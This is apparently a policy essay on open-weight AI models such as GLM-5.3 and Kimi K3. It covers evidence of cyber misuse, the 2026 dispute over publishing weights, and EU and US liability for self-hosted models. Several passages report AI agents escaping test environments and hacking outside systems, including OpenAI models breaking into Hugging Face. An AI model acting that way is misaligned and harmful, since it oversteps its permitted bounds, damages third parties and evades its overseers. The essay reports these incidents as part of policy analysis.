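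Attackers could have carried out the PHP2Shell attacks without an open-weight model. Defenders found the flaws using AI, a leak revealed them, and a sufficiently skilled group could have written the exploits by hand. The attackers could also have used GLM-5.3, which had been public for almost two months and is good at turning known flaws into exploits. Accounts of the attacks do not establish how the exploits were written.

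AI agents can also do harm by accident, without anyone misusing them. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed cases in summer 2026 in which agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. One of the disclosures concerned Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and others involved closed models.

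### Why missing attribution is weak evidence

On 6 October, before the wave of disclosures, Lambert argued that little had changed in the month since GLM-5.3's weights came out. According to Donweb's *GLM-5.3*, his point was that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert wrote that people who warned of disaster had made a falsifiable prediction and were "set up to be wrong". He later cited the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

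The absence of attributed attacks is weaker evidence of low misuse than it seems. After a break-in, investigators may find malicious code and traces of network traffic, but they can rarely tell from these which model, if any, helped write the code. The developer of a closed model may have a record of the attacker's requests, whereas the only record of a self-hosted model's use is on hardware that the attacker controls. Known cases of AI-assisted crime will therefore tend to involve closed models, even if criminals prefer open ones. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models because dedicated teams monitor and block malicious users.

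Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators can identify the model in one of every 50 attacks involving GLM-5.3. If there had been 20 such attacks, there would be about a 67% chance that none had been attributed to it (0.98^20). With 200 attacks, the chance would be about 2%. So a lack of attributed attacks would be consistent with 20 attacks but very unlikely with 200. Nobody knows the real identification rate, and it is probably lower in the first months, because victims often discover break-ins late and some never report them.

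Lambert's argument is stronger against the most dramatic predictions. If GLM-5.3 had let criminals shut down banks or power grids, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was responsible. The quiet first month is therefore good evidence against an immediate catastrophe. It is poor evidence against a gradual increase in ordinary break-ins, because investigators could easily attribute those to other causes.

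Attackers may also have had little use for the new ability. Saxe argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation with traditional techniques, and that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for years without transforming how attackers work. If he is right, a model that writes better exploits will do less harm than its test scores suggest, at least in the hands of experts. His argument applies less well to people who could not have written an exploit themselves. Criminals may also need more than a few months to adopt a new tool.

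Evidence from the systems attackers use would help more than further counts of break-ins. Police seizures, leaked chat logs and hijacked cloud systems, such as the one in the Japanese report, could show which models attackers run and what they ask the models to do.

### Defensive use on record

Defenders have less reason than attackers to hide which model they used, so successful defensive uses are more likely to become public. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain an attack by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. The education company DeepLearning.AI, in *when guardrails go wrong*, presents the incident as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

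Strict filters could hinder investigators, who may have to analyse malicious code and reconstruct an attack, because this work can look like preparing an attack. GLM-5.2 helps with exploits when asked. CAISI counts this as a gap in the model's safeguards, but it is also useful to someone trying to understand a break-in. One incident is not enough to show that open models help defenders more than attackers.

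The largest reported defensive effort is Z.ai's own. The company says it found 2,436 vulnerabilities, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The flaws affected operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, and some were about 40 years old. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* calls the flaws verified and names several partners in the search, including Tsinghua University, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security company Qi An Xin.

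The count comes from Z.ai, which had a new model to promote. Established security teams were involved, which makes the count more credible but also makes it harder to tell how much of the work the model did by itself. The number of flaws that maintainers have fixed would be a better measure of the benefit. Z.ai's code-scanning service, OpenVuln, runs GLM-5.3 for maintainers who don't have a server for it.

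Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. This is plausible, since the owner of an obscure program may be unable to afford an expert and not allowed to send the code to an outside company. But someone still has to fix the flaws the model finds, and neglected systems often have nobody to do it.

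The Japanese institute proposes that companies deciding which flaws to repair first consider which ones AI models have exploited in tests, along with existing severity ratings and lists of flaws that attackers already use. A company would check whether it runs the affected version of the software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether it has installed the patch. The institute has not tested whether this improves the order of repairs.

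### Evidence on GLM-5.1 itself

CAISI and the British and Japanese institutes tested GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or both, but not GLM-5.1. The main direct evidence of GLM-5.1's hacking ability is still Z.ai's own CyberGym score of 68.7, compared with 84.5 for GLM-5.3. That score does not show whether GLM-5.1 can exploit the flaws it finds.

The results for GLM-5.2 give a rough upper limit on what GLM-5.1, an earlier version of the same model, can do. GLM-5.2 did not gain full control using any of the 41 flaws in the Japanese tests, and it solved none of Anthropic's 100 binary exploitation tasks. GLM-5.1 probably cannot build a complete exploit for a modern browser by itself either. It could still help an attacker with simpler work, such as writing scripts or deceptive messages, but older models can do that too.

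GLM-5.1's refusals are harder to estimate from those of its successor, GLM-5.2, because refusals depend on the last stages of training, which Z.ai may have changed between versions. GLM-5.1 could be either stricter or more permissive. It was not named in connection with any of the attacks described above, but because people can host the model themselves, this is only weak evidence that it hasn't been misused. Anyone with a suitable server could learn more about its abilities by running ExploitBench, which is public. A full run on GLM-5.3 cost less than $700.

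## The arguments for and against publishing capable models

Whether developers should publish models like GLM-5.3 depends on what tests show the models can do, on the benefits of publishing them, and on how people weigh those benefits against the risks. In July 2026, most of the American AI industry disagreed with Anthropic on this question, at least in public.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of website programming, at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that a US ban on the most advanced Chinese models was possible. Officials who opposed heavy regulation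 had blocked several similar plans, but some of those officials had since left. The government also accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and Microsoft's later copy also lists Amazon and SpaceX. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* named Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined to sign.

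Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

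Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia makes the chips that self-hosters need, and Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) put the cost of a cluster for the most capable version of K3 at several million dollars. Microsoft and Amazon rent out such machines. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models (Artzi, *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*). Anthropic earns its money from closed models and has never published a model's weights.

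OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, though both have published smaller ones. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's signature on the letter is therefore weak evidence of how it sees the risks. Commercial interest is a reason to check each side's claims, but it doesn't make any of them false.

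### The case for publishing

The signatories and others who favour open weights make five main claims:

1. Publishing widens access to AI and increases competition.
2. It prevents a few companies or states from keeping the technology to themselves.
3. It allows outsiders to study the models.
4. It gives users privacy and independence.
5. It helps defenders more than attackers.

Only the claim about defenders concerns the risk of attacks directly. The others describe benefits that a large enough harm could outweigh.

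There is good evidence that open-weight models improve access and competition. Most office work does not need the best model available, and one investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60% of the price. Without open models, the market would be very concentrated. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), written by an employee of the open-weight developer Reflection, reports that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that US companies use through APIs. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) predicts that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would mostly hurt firms that cannot afford the large American labs' models.

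Cheap open models may, however, undercut the companies that pay for the most expensive research. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, it got cheaply what Anthropic had spent a great deal to develop, and investors would have less reason to pay for the next advance. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who personally supports open models, has called them "inherently decelerationist". The technology writer Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts the accusation against Moonshot because Fable 5 had been available only briefly. He adds that Anthropic itself built a library of pirated books and paid a large settlement to authors. Reduced investment is also a problem only for people who want AI to advance quickly. The day after his reply, Amodei and more than 1,300 other employees of AI companies signed a petition asking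 for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People who share that aim might welcome somewhat less investment.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, considers concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises her comments to MIT Technology Review as saying that openness can prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. A company that controls the only good models can raise prices or turn customers away, and a government can order it to do so. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* applies the argument to activists under authoritarian rule and calls such models the one thing that lets them fight back. This is an exaggeration, but activists do have good reason to prefer a model that no company can switch off.

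Publishing weights spreads only one part of the technology. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) explains that a few companies and countries still control the chips and cloud services. Open models can create new dependence on them. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models in South Africa as part of its own cloud service. New open models also depend on the few companies able to train them, which can stop publishing at any time. Open weights therefore limit the power of companies that sell access to models much more than the power of those that own the hardware. They also do nothing to prevent what Amodei fears most, that an authoritarian government will train the most powerful model in secret.

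Publishing a model's weights lets researchers alter it, study its internal workings and repeat one another's experiments. Researchers could not have run the tampering tests on 21 models without the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

The signatories go further and argue that outside scrutiny makes models safer, as it has made open-source software safer. The comparison is weaker here because nobody can find a fault by reading 754 billion weights the way a programmer can by reading code, and people who misuse a model will not install a safer one. Even in software, publication does not guarantee that anyone checks the code. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a small open-source component, put governments and banks around the world at risk. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI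 argues that weights alone are not enough for science, which needs fully open models. Much research also doesn't need the newest model, so the benefit to science is a better argument for publishing models in general than for publishing the most dangerous ones.

Privacy and independence matter most to organisations with confidential data. The law firm Mishcon de Reya uses open-weight models for material that cannot leave its systems, and for security tests that commercial models refuse even when the client has authorised them in writing (*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026). Governments have similar reasons for using open-weight models. Ukraine is basing its national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma, which it can adapt itself. Z.ai cited the US order that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June as proof that customers could not rely on American models,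 and its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web.

People who host a model themselves are still affected by how the developer trained it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that a Chinese model running on American hardware may still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre. It also cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Masnick answers that users can adjust a model they host themselves. However, they have to discover a bias before they can correct it.

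The most disputed argument is the signatories' claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. Hugging Face's experience in July supports it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts how the safeguards of Claude Opus and Fable blocked much of the company's investigation of the break-in. Mishcon de Reya concludes that such safeguards hinder only people who follow the rules, but they also stop attackers who have no good alternative.

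In his August 2026 essay *The Defender's Window*, Brockman gives reasons to think AI could eventually favour defence. OpenAI is training models to write very secure code, and models can increasingly prove mathematically that a program is free of certain flaws. He asked a publicly available OpenAI model to check his own simple website. The model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent about an hour fixing them.

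But Brockman used a closed model, and OpenAI gives only defenders it trusts access to its models' strongest hacking abilities. His essay supports equipping defenders quickly, which a company can do without giving everyone the same tools. The case for publishing is stronger for defenders these programmes leave out, such as volunteers who maintain free software or small firms abroad. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and nobody has yet measured which it helps more.

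### The case against publishing beyond some level of capability

Amodei and others who want limits generally accept that most models are safe to publish. Their argument concerns the most capable ones:

1. Some capabilities would allow a small group to cause mass harm.
2. The developer cannot monitor or recall copies of a published model.
3. Defence against some attacks takes longer than the attack.
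4. Developers should therefore publish such a model only after tests have shown that the risk is acceptable.

The claim about mass harm is partly a forecast. Amodei worries that capable models "may be able to" turn viruses into weapons that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. He offers no evidence that any current model can do this, and Techdirt (2026), Masnick's site, calls the warning "a bit of fear-mongering". The hacking ability of GLM-5.3 is much better documented. Mishcon de Reya reasonably suggests that the argument for restriction becomes much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at hacking. But a release can't be reversed, so a rule that waited for proof of mass harm would come too late to prevent it, and the decision has to rest partly on a forecast.

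Hardly anyone disputes that published weights can't be recalled. The signatories of the July letter acknowledge this but answer that closed models can fail too. OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI took about ten days to notice. Closed weights therefore don't guarantee control, though OpenAI could shut those models down once it knew. With open weights, the police also have to do more of the work of finding people who misuse the models. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, urges the UK to act before criminal use becomes routine by clarifying how its investigatory powers apply.

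Masnick objects that compulsory tests could become an expensive formality that only the largest companies can afford. Amodei speaks favourably of proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Such an exemption would answer much of the objection, but it would not help a small company that trains a very capable model cheaply. Mishcon de Reya considers a capability threshold the right structure but does not want AI labs to set it alone. Treating open and closed models equally would also require different tests for each, because users can remove the safeguards only from open models.

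Masnick also asks why Amodei wants action against distillation if tests would catch dangerous models however their developers trained them. Amodei replies that distillation is a separate concern because China could use it to catch up despite having fewer chips. That is a national security concern, which testing would not address. But Masnick is right that action against distillation would also hold back Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

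### Software flaws and pathogens

How much the speed of defence matters depends on the kind of attack. Software and biology are close to opposite extremes:

| | Flaw in software | Newly engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs | A computer and a working exploit | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
| What defenders have to do | Write and test a repair | Develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug |
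| How protection reaches people | By download, often automatically | In doses that someone has to transport and administer |
| Time needed | Days to months for most users | About a year at best, usually much longer |
| Who remains exposed | Users who don't update | Everyone who has not yet had the vaccine or drug |

Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated vaccines against Covid-19. The first American authorisation came in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating the public took far longer. A model that designs a vaccine in a day would shorten only part of this process, because trials, manufacturing and delivery also take time. In software, by contrast, a model that finds a flaw can often also write the fix.

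Giving defenders access to a new ability before attackers can download it is very useful against hacking but does little against a pandemic, because pandemic countermeasures take much longer to reach people than software repairs. Suppose defenders get a five-month head start. A software repair that takes three months to reach most users would arrive in time, but a pandemic countermeasure that takes 24 months would leave people exposed for 19 months, or for 12 if the head start were extended to a year. To protect people from a pandemic, defenders would need either years of preparation or a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge altogether.

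Brockman's optimism and Amodei's pessimism are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Brockman writes about software and Amodei's main example is biology. Even in biology, the table lists one advantage for defenders, which is that an attacker has to do difficult physical work. Advice from a model removes only some of the obstacles, and nobody has shown publicly how much it would help a beginner succeed in a real laboratory.

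The safeguards research also suggests a compromise. Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking, so a developer could remove material on dangerous viruses and publish a model that still programs well. This would help protect people from biological threats, where defence is slowest, and most users would lose little.

### Restraint when others keep publishing

A common reply is that a cautious developer achieves little if others publish anyway. Tech Policy Press points out that the companies releasing the most capable open weights, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, are mostly outside the US government's reach. Mishcon de Reya expects that keeping weights closed will gain time but not change the long-term outcome.

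The reply depends on the others actually publishing. Few companies can train such models, and some have begun to hold back. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of K3.1 Pro. The Chinese government may also intervene. In July, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), it was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models.

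If a developer withholds a model and a rival publishes an equivalent one three months later, the developer has delayed public access by three months. That delay is useful against hacking but almost no use against a pathogen, so unilateral restraint is least effective where the possible harm is greatest. For biology, the objection that a rival will publish anyway is therefore an argument for an international agreement. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too.

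Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, grants the risks but thinks that if the US stopped publishing open-weight models, the world would be left with less safe Chinese ones. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety standards. The US could then share its safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

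Better American models might win over businesses, but criminals would still choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Hedlin's plan also depends on tamper-resistant safeguards, which nobody has yet demonstrated in a frontier model. His argument about negotiation is more convincing. If both countries publish frontier models, both have something to give up, and China has less reason to see an American proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry.

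### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could settle a good part of the dispute, though much of it does not exist yet:

| Disputed question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Can a published model help a beginner make a biological weapon? | Supervised trials with harmless substitutes, comparing people with and without an unrestricted model |
| Does broad access help defenders more than attackers? | Numbers of flaws repaired and exploited, and the time between a model's release and each |
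| Can safeguards in the weights withstand tampering? | Repeated attacks by outsiders on large models |
| Does one developer's restraint delay the spread of an ability? | The time until a rival publishes an equivalent model |
| Do open models lower prices and reduce dependence? | Prices and market shares before and after major releases |

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose two officials agree that publishing a model would bring businesses $10 billion and add a one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, a hundredth of the gain. One official would publish the model. The other might object that businesses get the money while everyone shares a risk they never agreed to, or that no one should risk a catastrophe, however large the gain.

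People also differ about whom they would rather trust with a powerful technology. Someone who most fears governments and large companies will accept more crime in exchange for wider access, while someone who most fears terrorists may accept more concentrated power. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, call this a false choice and want both decentralised innovation and serious safety oversight. Oversight that the largest labs don't control would ease the conflict but not remove it, because someone would still need the power to stop a release.

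Who should bear the burden of proof is also a question of values. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The stricter rule that Özcan and colleagues propose puts the burden on developers. When tests are inconclusive, as they often are, the first rule leads to publication and the second to withholding the weights.

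## Responsibility: who answers for a self-hosted model

Once a developer decides to publish a model, many other people decide what its copies do. When a copy harms someone, "responsible" can mean several things. A person is a cause of the harm if it would not have happened without something they did. They may or may not have been able to prevent it. They are to blame if they failed to act as they should have, and they are legally liable if a court can make them pay for the damage. People are often responsible in one of these senses but not another. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a parked car is a cause of the injury but not to blame, yet in Germany the car's keeper normally has to pay.

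With a closed model, the developer is a cause of what the model does and can also prevent much of the harm. Z.ai gave GLM-5.1 its abilities and refusals, so it is one cause of what every copy does, but because it published the weights, it cannot intervene in the copies that others run. A hosting company can cut off a customer within minutes, but it did not build the model and may know little about its weaknesses. The customer decides what to use the model for, and may be to blame for a bad choice.

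### The work that passes to a self-hoster

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) lists the jobs that fall to an organisation running GLM-5.2 itself: access control, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and enforcing rules of use. The organisation also has to install updates and deal with incidents. A hosting company takes over part of this work. The exact division depends on the contract, but it will often look like this:

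| Task | What the hosting company does | What stays with its customer |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Secures the servers and issues access keys | Decides which staff and programs get a key |
| Logging | Records traffic for billing and security | Keeps the requests and answers it may need to explain a mistake |
| Filtering | May offer filters and ban abusers | Chooses filters that suit its own users |
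| Testing | Checks that the model runs properly | Checks that the model is good enough for the job |
| Updates | Installs new weights and repairs the software | Tests its product again after each change |
| Incident response | Handles attacks on its servers | Stops the harmful use and informs the people affected |

A self-hoster has to do everything in both columns. Hosting companies are most useful for updates. As the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out, whoever hosts a model can give every user a corrected version at once, which restores some of the protection of a closed model. They are least useful for testing, because they don't know whether a customer is using the model to write advertisements or to check prescriptions.

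Many self-hosters neglect even access control. Ollama, one of the most popular programs for running models on one's own machine, has no password protection by default. In February 2026, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* counted 12,269 installations that anyone on the internet could use, including 1,829 in the United States, 1,425 in France and 1,364 in Germany. In some cases, strangers could also copy weights that the owner had fine-tuned privately. Earlier, Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* found just over 1,100 exposed servers, about a fifth of them actively offering models to unauthorised users. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, counted about 25,000, with 7,600 in the EU that accepted changes from anyone.

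These counts don't establish a trend, because the searchers used different methods. They also don't show what share of self-hosters is careless, since a search of the internet misses closed-off servers. Many of the exposed machines probably belong to hobbyists with models far smaller than GLM-5.1. Still, an intruder who uses one for a crime leaves a trail to its owner. insecurestack puts the immediate responsibility on cloud companies such as Hetzner and OVH, which advertise self-hosting without explaining the risks well. There seems to be little comparable evidence on how well hosting companies meet this responsibility.

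### What the MIT licence can exclude

Under the MIT licence, Z.ai provides GLM-5.1 "as is", gives no warranty and accepts no liability for damage. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that open-source licences typically disclaim all warranties and liabilities.

The disclaimer will usually protect Z.ai from claims by a company that downloads the model. A company that downloads GLM-5.1 for free and loses a week fixing faulty code it wrote has little chance of compensation. But national law limits what a disclaimer can exclude. In Germany, for example, nobody can exclude liability for deliberate harm in advance.

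The disclaimer also cannot bind people who never accepted the licence, such as a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot that runs on the model. It does not protect the robot's maker from the pedestrian's claim either. It mainly makes it harder for the maker to recover the money from Z.ai, so a company that builds a product with free weights should expect to pay for the harm their faults cause.

### Product liability for software

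Product liability makes the manufacturer of a defective product compensate people it injures, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this to software, including AI systems, for products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. No contract can exclude or limit this liability towards an injured person. But the directive works through national laws, and some will be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

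The new directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, and only individuals can claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Those customers can't claim under the directive because they have lost only money. A company can't claim either if hackers use GLM-5.3 to break into its network.

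Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect, and a list of warnings does not make it safe. Nobody yet knows what the public can expect of a language model. The law professor Andrew Tettenborn said in MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* that proving a defect is difficult enough with a normal product. The directive makes it easier by letting a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court has to presume one unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. According to the preamble, claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works inside.

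A company that builds GLM-5.1 into a product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, including the model. It is still liable if the fault was in the weights it downloaded. If a volunteer published those weights outside any business, the company is liable and the volunteer is not.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would usually place light fine-tuning below this threshold, and reinforcement learning or the removal of refusals above it. They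 would also treat anyone who becomes a provider under the AI Act by modifying a model as a manufacturer. That would be simple, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the AI Act leaves unclear how much modification makes someone a provider.

A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. This defence works well for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but badly for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change the model's answers on subjects the new training data did not cover.

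### Whether Z.ai counts as a manufacturer

A developer that sells a model commercially can be liable as the maker of a defective component, alongside the company that built it into a product. It is much less clear whether this applies to a developer that gives the weights away.

Z.ai published GLM-5.1 in April 2026, so the old 1985 product liability directive applies, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether software is a product under that directive. EU product law normally goes by the date when each item reaches the market, and it is uncertain how that applies to a file that people keep downloading for years.

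The new directive also leaves out free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to a public repository does not by itself count as commercial. But Z.ai sells access to the same model, and the free weights advertise that service. The directive's preamble treats free goods supplied in a sponsoring campaign as commercial, and Z.ai's release seems closer to that than to a volunteer's hobby project. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, is clearer: free software is not commercial if its manufacturer does not monetise it (European Union, 2024). By that test, Z.ai's release would probably be commercial. But as inno3's *Open Source and AI* explains, the EU's laws exempt open source by different criteria, so a court need not apply the same test to the directive. It could also doubt whether a model released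 without its training data is open-source software.

A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and the MIT licence authorises everyone to modify GLM-5.1. Read literally, this would make Z.ai answer for every fine-tuned copy, and the people who did the fine-tuning would not count as manufacturers. Courts are unlikely to read it that way. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. Similar reasoning could reasonably apply to a licence granted to everyone.

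A manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps control of its product and can be liable if the product becomes unsafe without an update. If Z.ai publishes corrected weights, it should not be liable to self-hosters who ignore them. If Z.ai learns of a dangerous fault and publishes nothing, it is unclear whether its ability to upload new files is enough to make it liable.

Even if Z.ai is liable, an injured person in Europe would have to pursue a Chinese company. In such cases, the directive lets people claim from the importer, the person who places a foreign product on the EU market. This rule is easy to apply to physical goods such as toasters, but a company that downloads weights for its own use has not clearly imported anything for anyone else.

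### Negligence and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Where product liability does not apply, an injured person can usually still claim for negligence under national law. They have to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Negligence can cover some harms that product liability leaves out, such as damage to a person's reputation.

Hacker and Holweg argue that each party has to do what is possible and reasonable given its control over the model. They rely on a 2013 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but it had to act once someone told it about a harmful one. This reasoning applies well to a hosting company, which can investigate and close a customer's account if a victim complains that the customer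 is producing defamatory text. It applies to Z.ai only for the service it runs itself.

Breaking the AI Act could also support a negligence claim. Some national laws let people sue over the breach of a rule meant to protect them, and Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act contains such rules.

The main obstacle is proof, because a victim may not know which model was involved, and any records are on the defendant's server. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

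A year later, the European Parliament was arguing about whether to bring the rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and fines do not compensate the people harmed. Some centre-right members also see a gap. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the policy researcher Risto Uuk names the German conservative Axel Voss as one of them.

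### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A company that feeds customer letters into GLM-5.1 is the controller whether it runs the model itself or pays a host to run it. A host that handles the letters on the company's behalf is a processor, which must have a contract with the company, follow its instructions and keep the data secure. Z.ai is neither controller nor processor of the data put into a copy it has no access to, though it may be the controller of any personal data it used in training.

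Self-hosting removes one party that could leak the data, but the company then has to secure everything itself. If data leaks, the company normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities, which is hard to do properly without logs. People can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the product liability rules do not affect those claims. Enforcement is difficult when the authorities cannot find out who runs a server, which insecurestack says is the case for the 7,600 exposed machines in the EU.

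In December 2024, Europe's data protection authorities took the view that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that organisations using one should check whether its developer processed the data lawfully. Z.ai has not disclosed where GLM-5.1's training data came from, so a self-hoster can hardly make this check.

### American law

In the United States, product liability and negligence are mostly matters of state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The best-known lawsuits concern services that developers run themselves. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI, Character.AI settled, and courts refused to give chatbots the immunity websites have for their users' posts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats California's case against the OpenAI Foundation as a test of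 whether laws written for people can deal with breaches by a company's models and agents.

Developers of open-weight models have been in court too, but in cases that offer little guidance on whether a developer is responsible for a copy that somebody else runs. Authors sued Meta for copying their books to train its Llama models, not for harm done with the published weights, and a federal judge ruled for Meta in June 2025. In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other groups sued five developers, including Meta, under California's unfair competition law, seeking court orders rather than compensation. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents in which companies' own agents attacked outside systems.

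Congress could decide who is liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes a bill by a Democratic and a Republican senator that would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026, senators of both parties also called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse.

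### A patient harmed at a clinic

Suppose a German company fine-tunes GLM-5.1 on medical texts. A software maker builds the result into a program that summarises patient records and starts selling it under its own name in January 2027. A hosting company runs the model, and a clinic uses the program. One summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction.

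| Party | Most likely claim against it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker | Product liability for the program | How many omissions the public has to accept from such a program |
| Company that fine-tuned the model | Product liability for a defective component | Whether the fine-tuning caused the omission |
| Hosting company | Negligence | Whether running a model also makes it the manufacturer of a component |
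| Clinic | Medical negligence | How far a doctor may rely on a summary |
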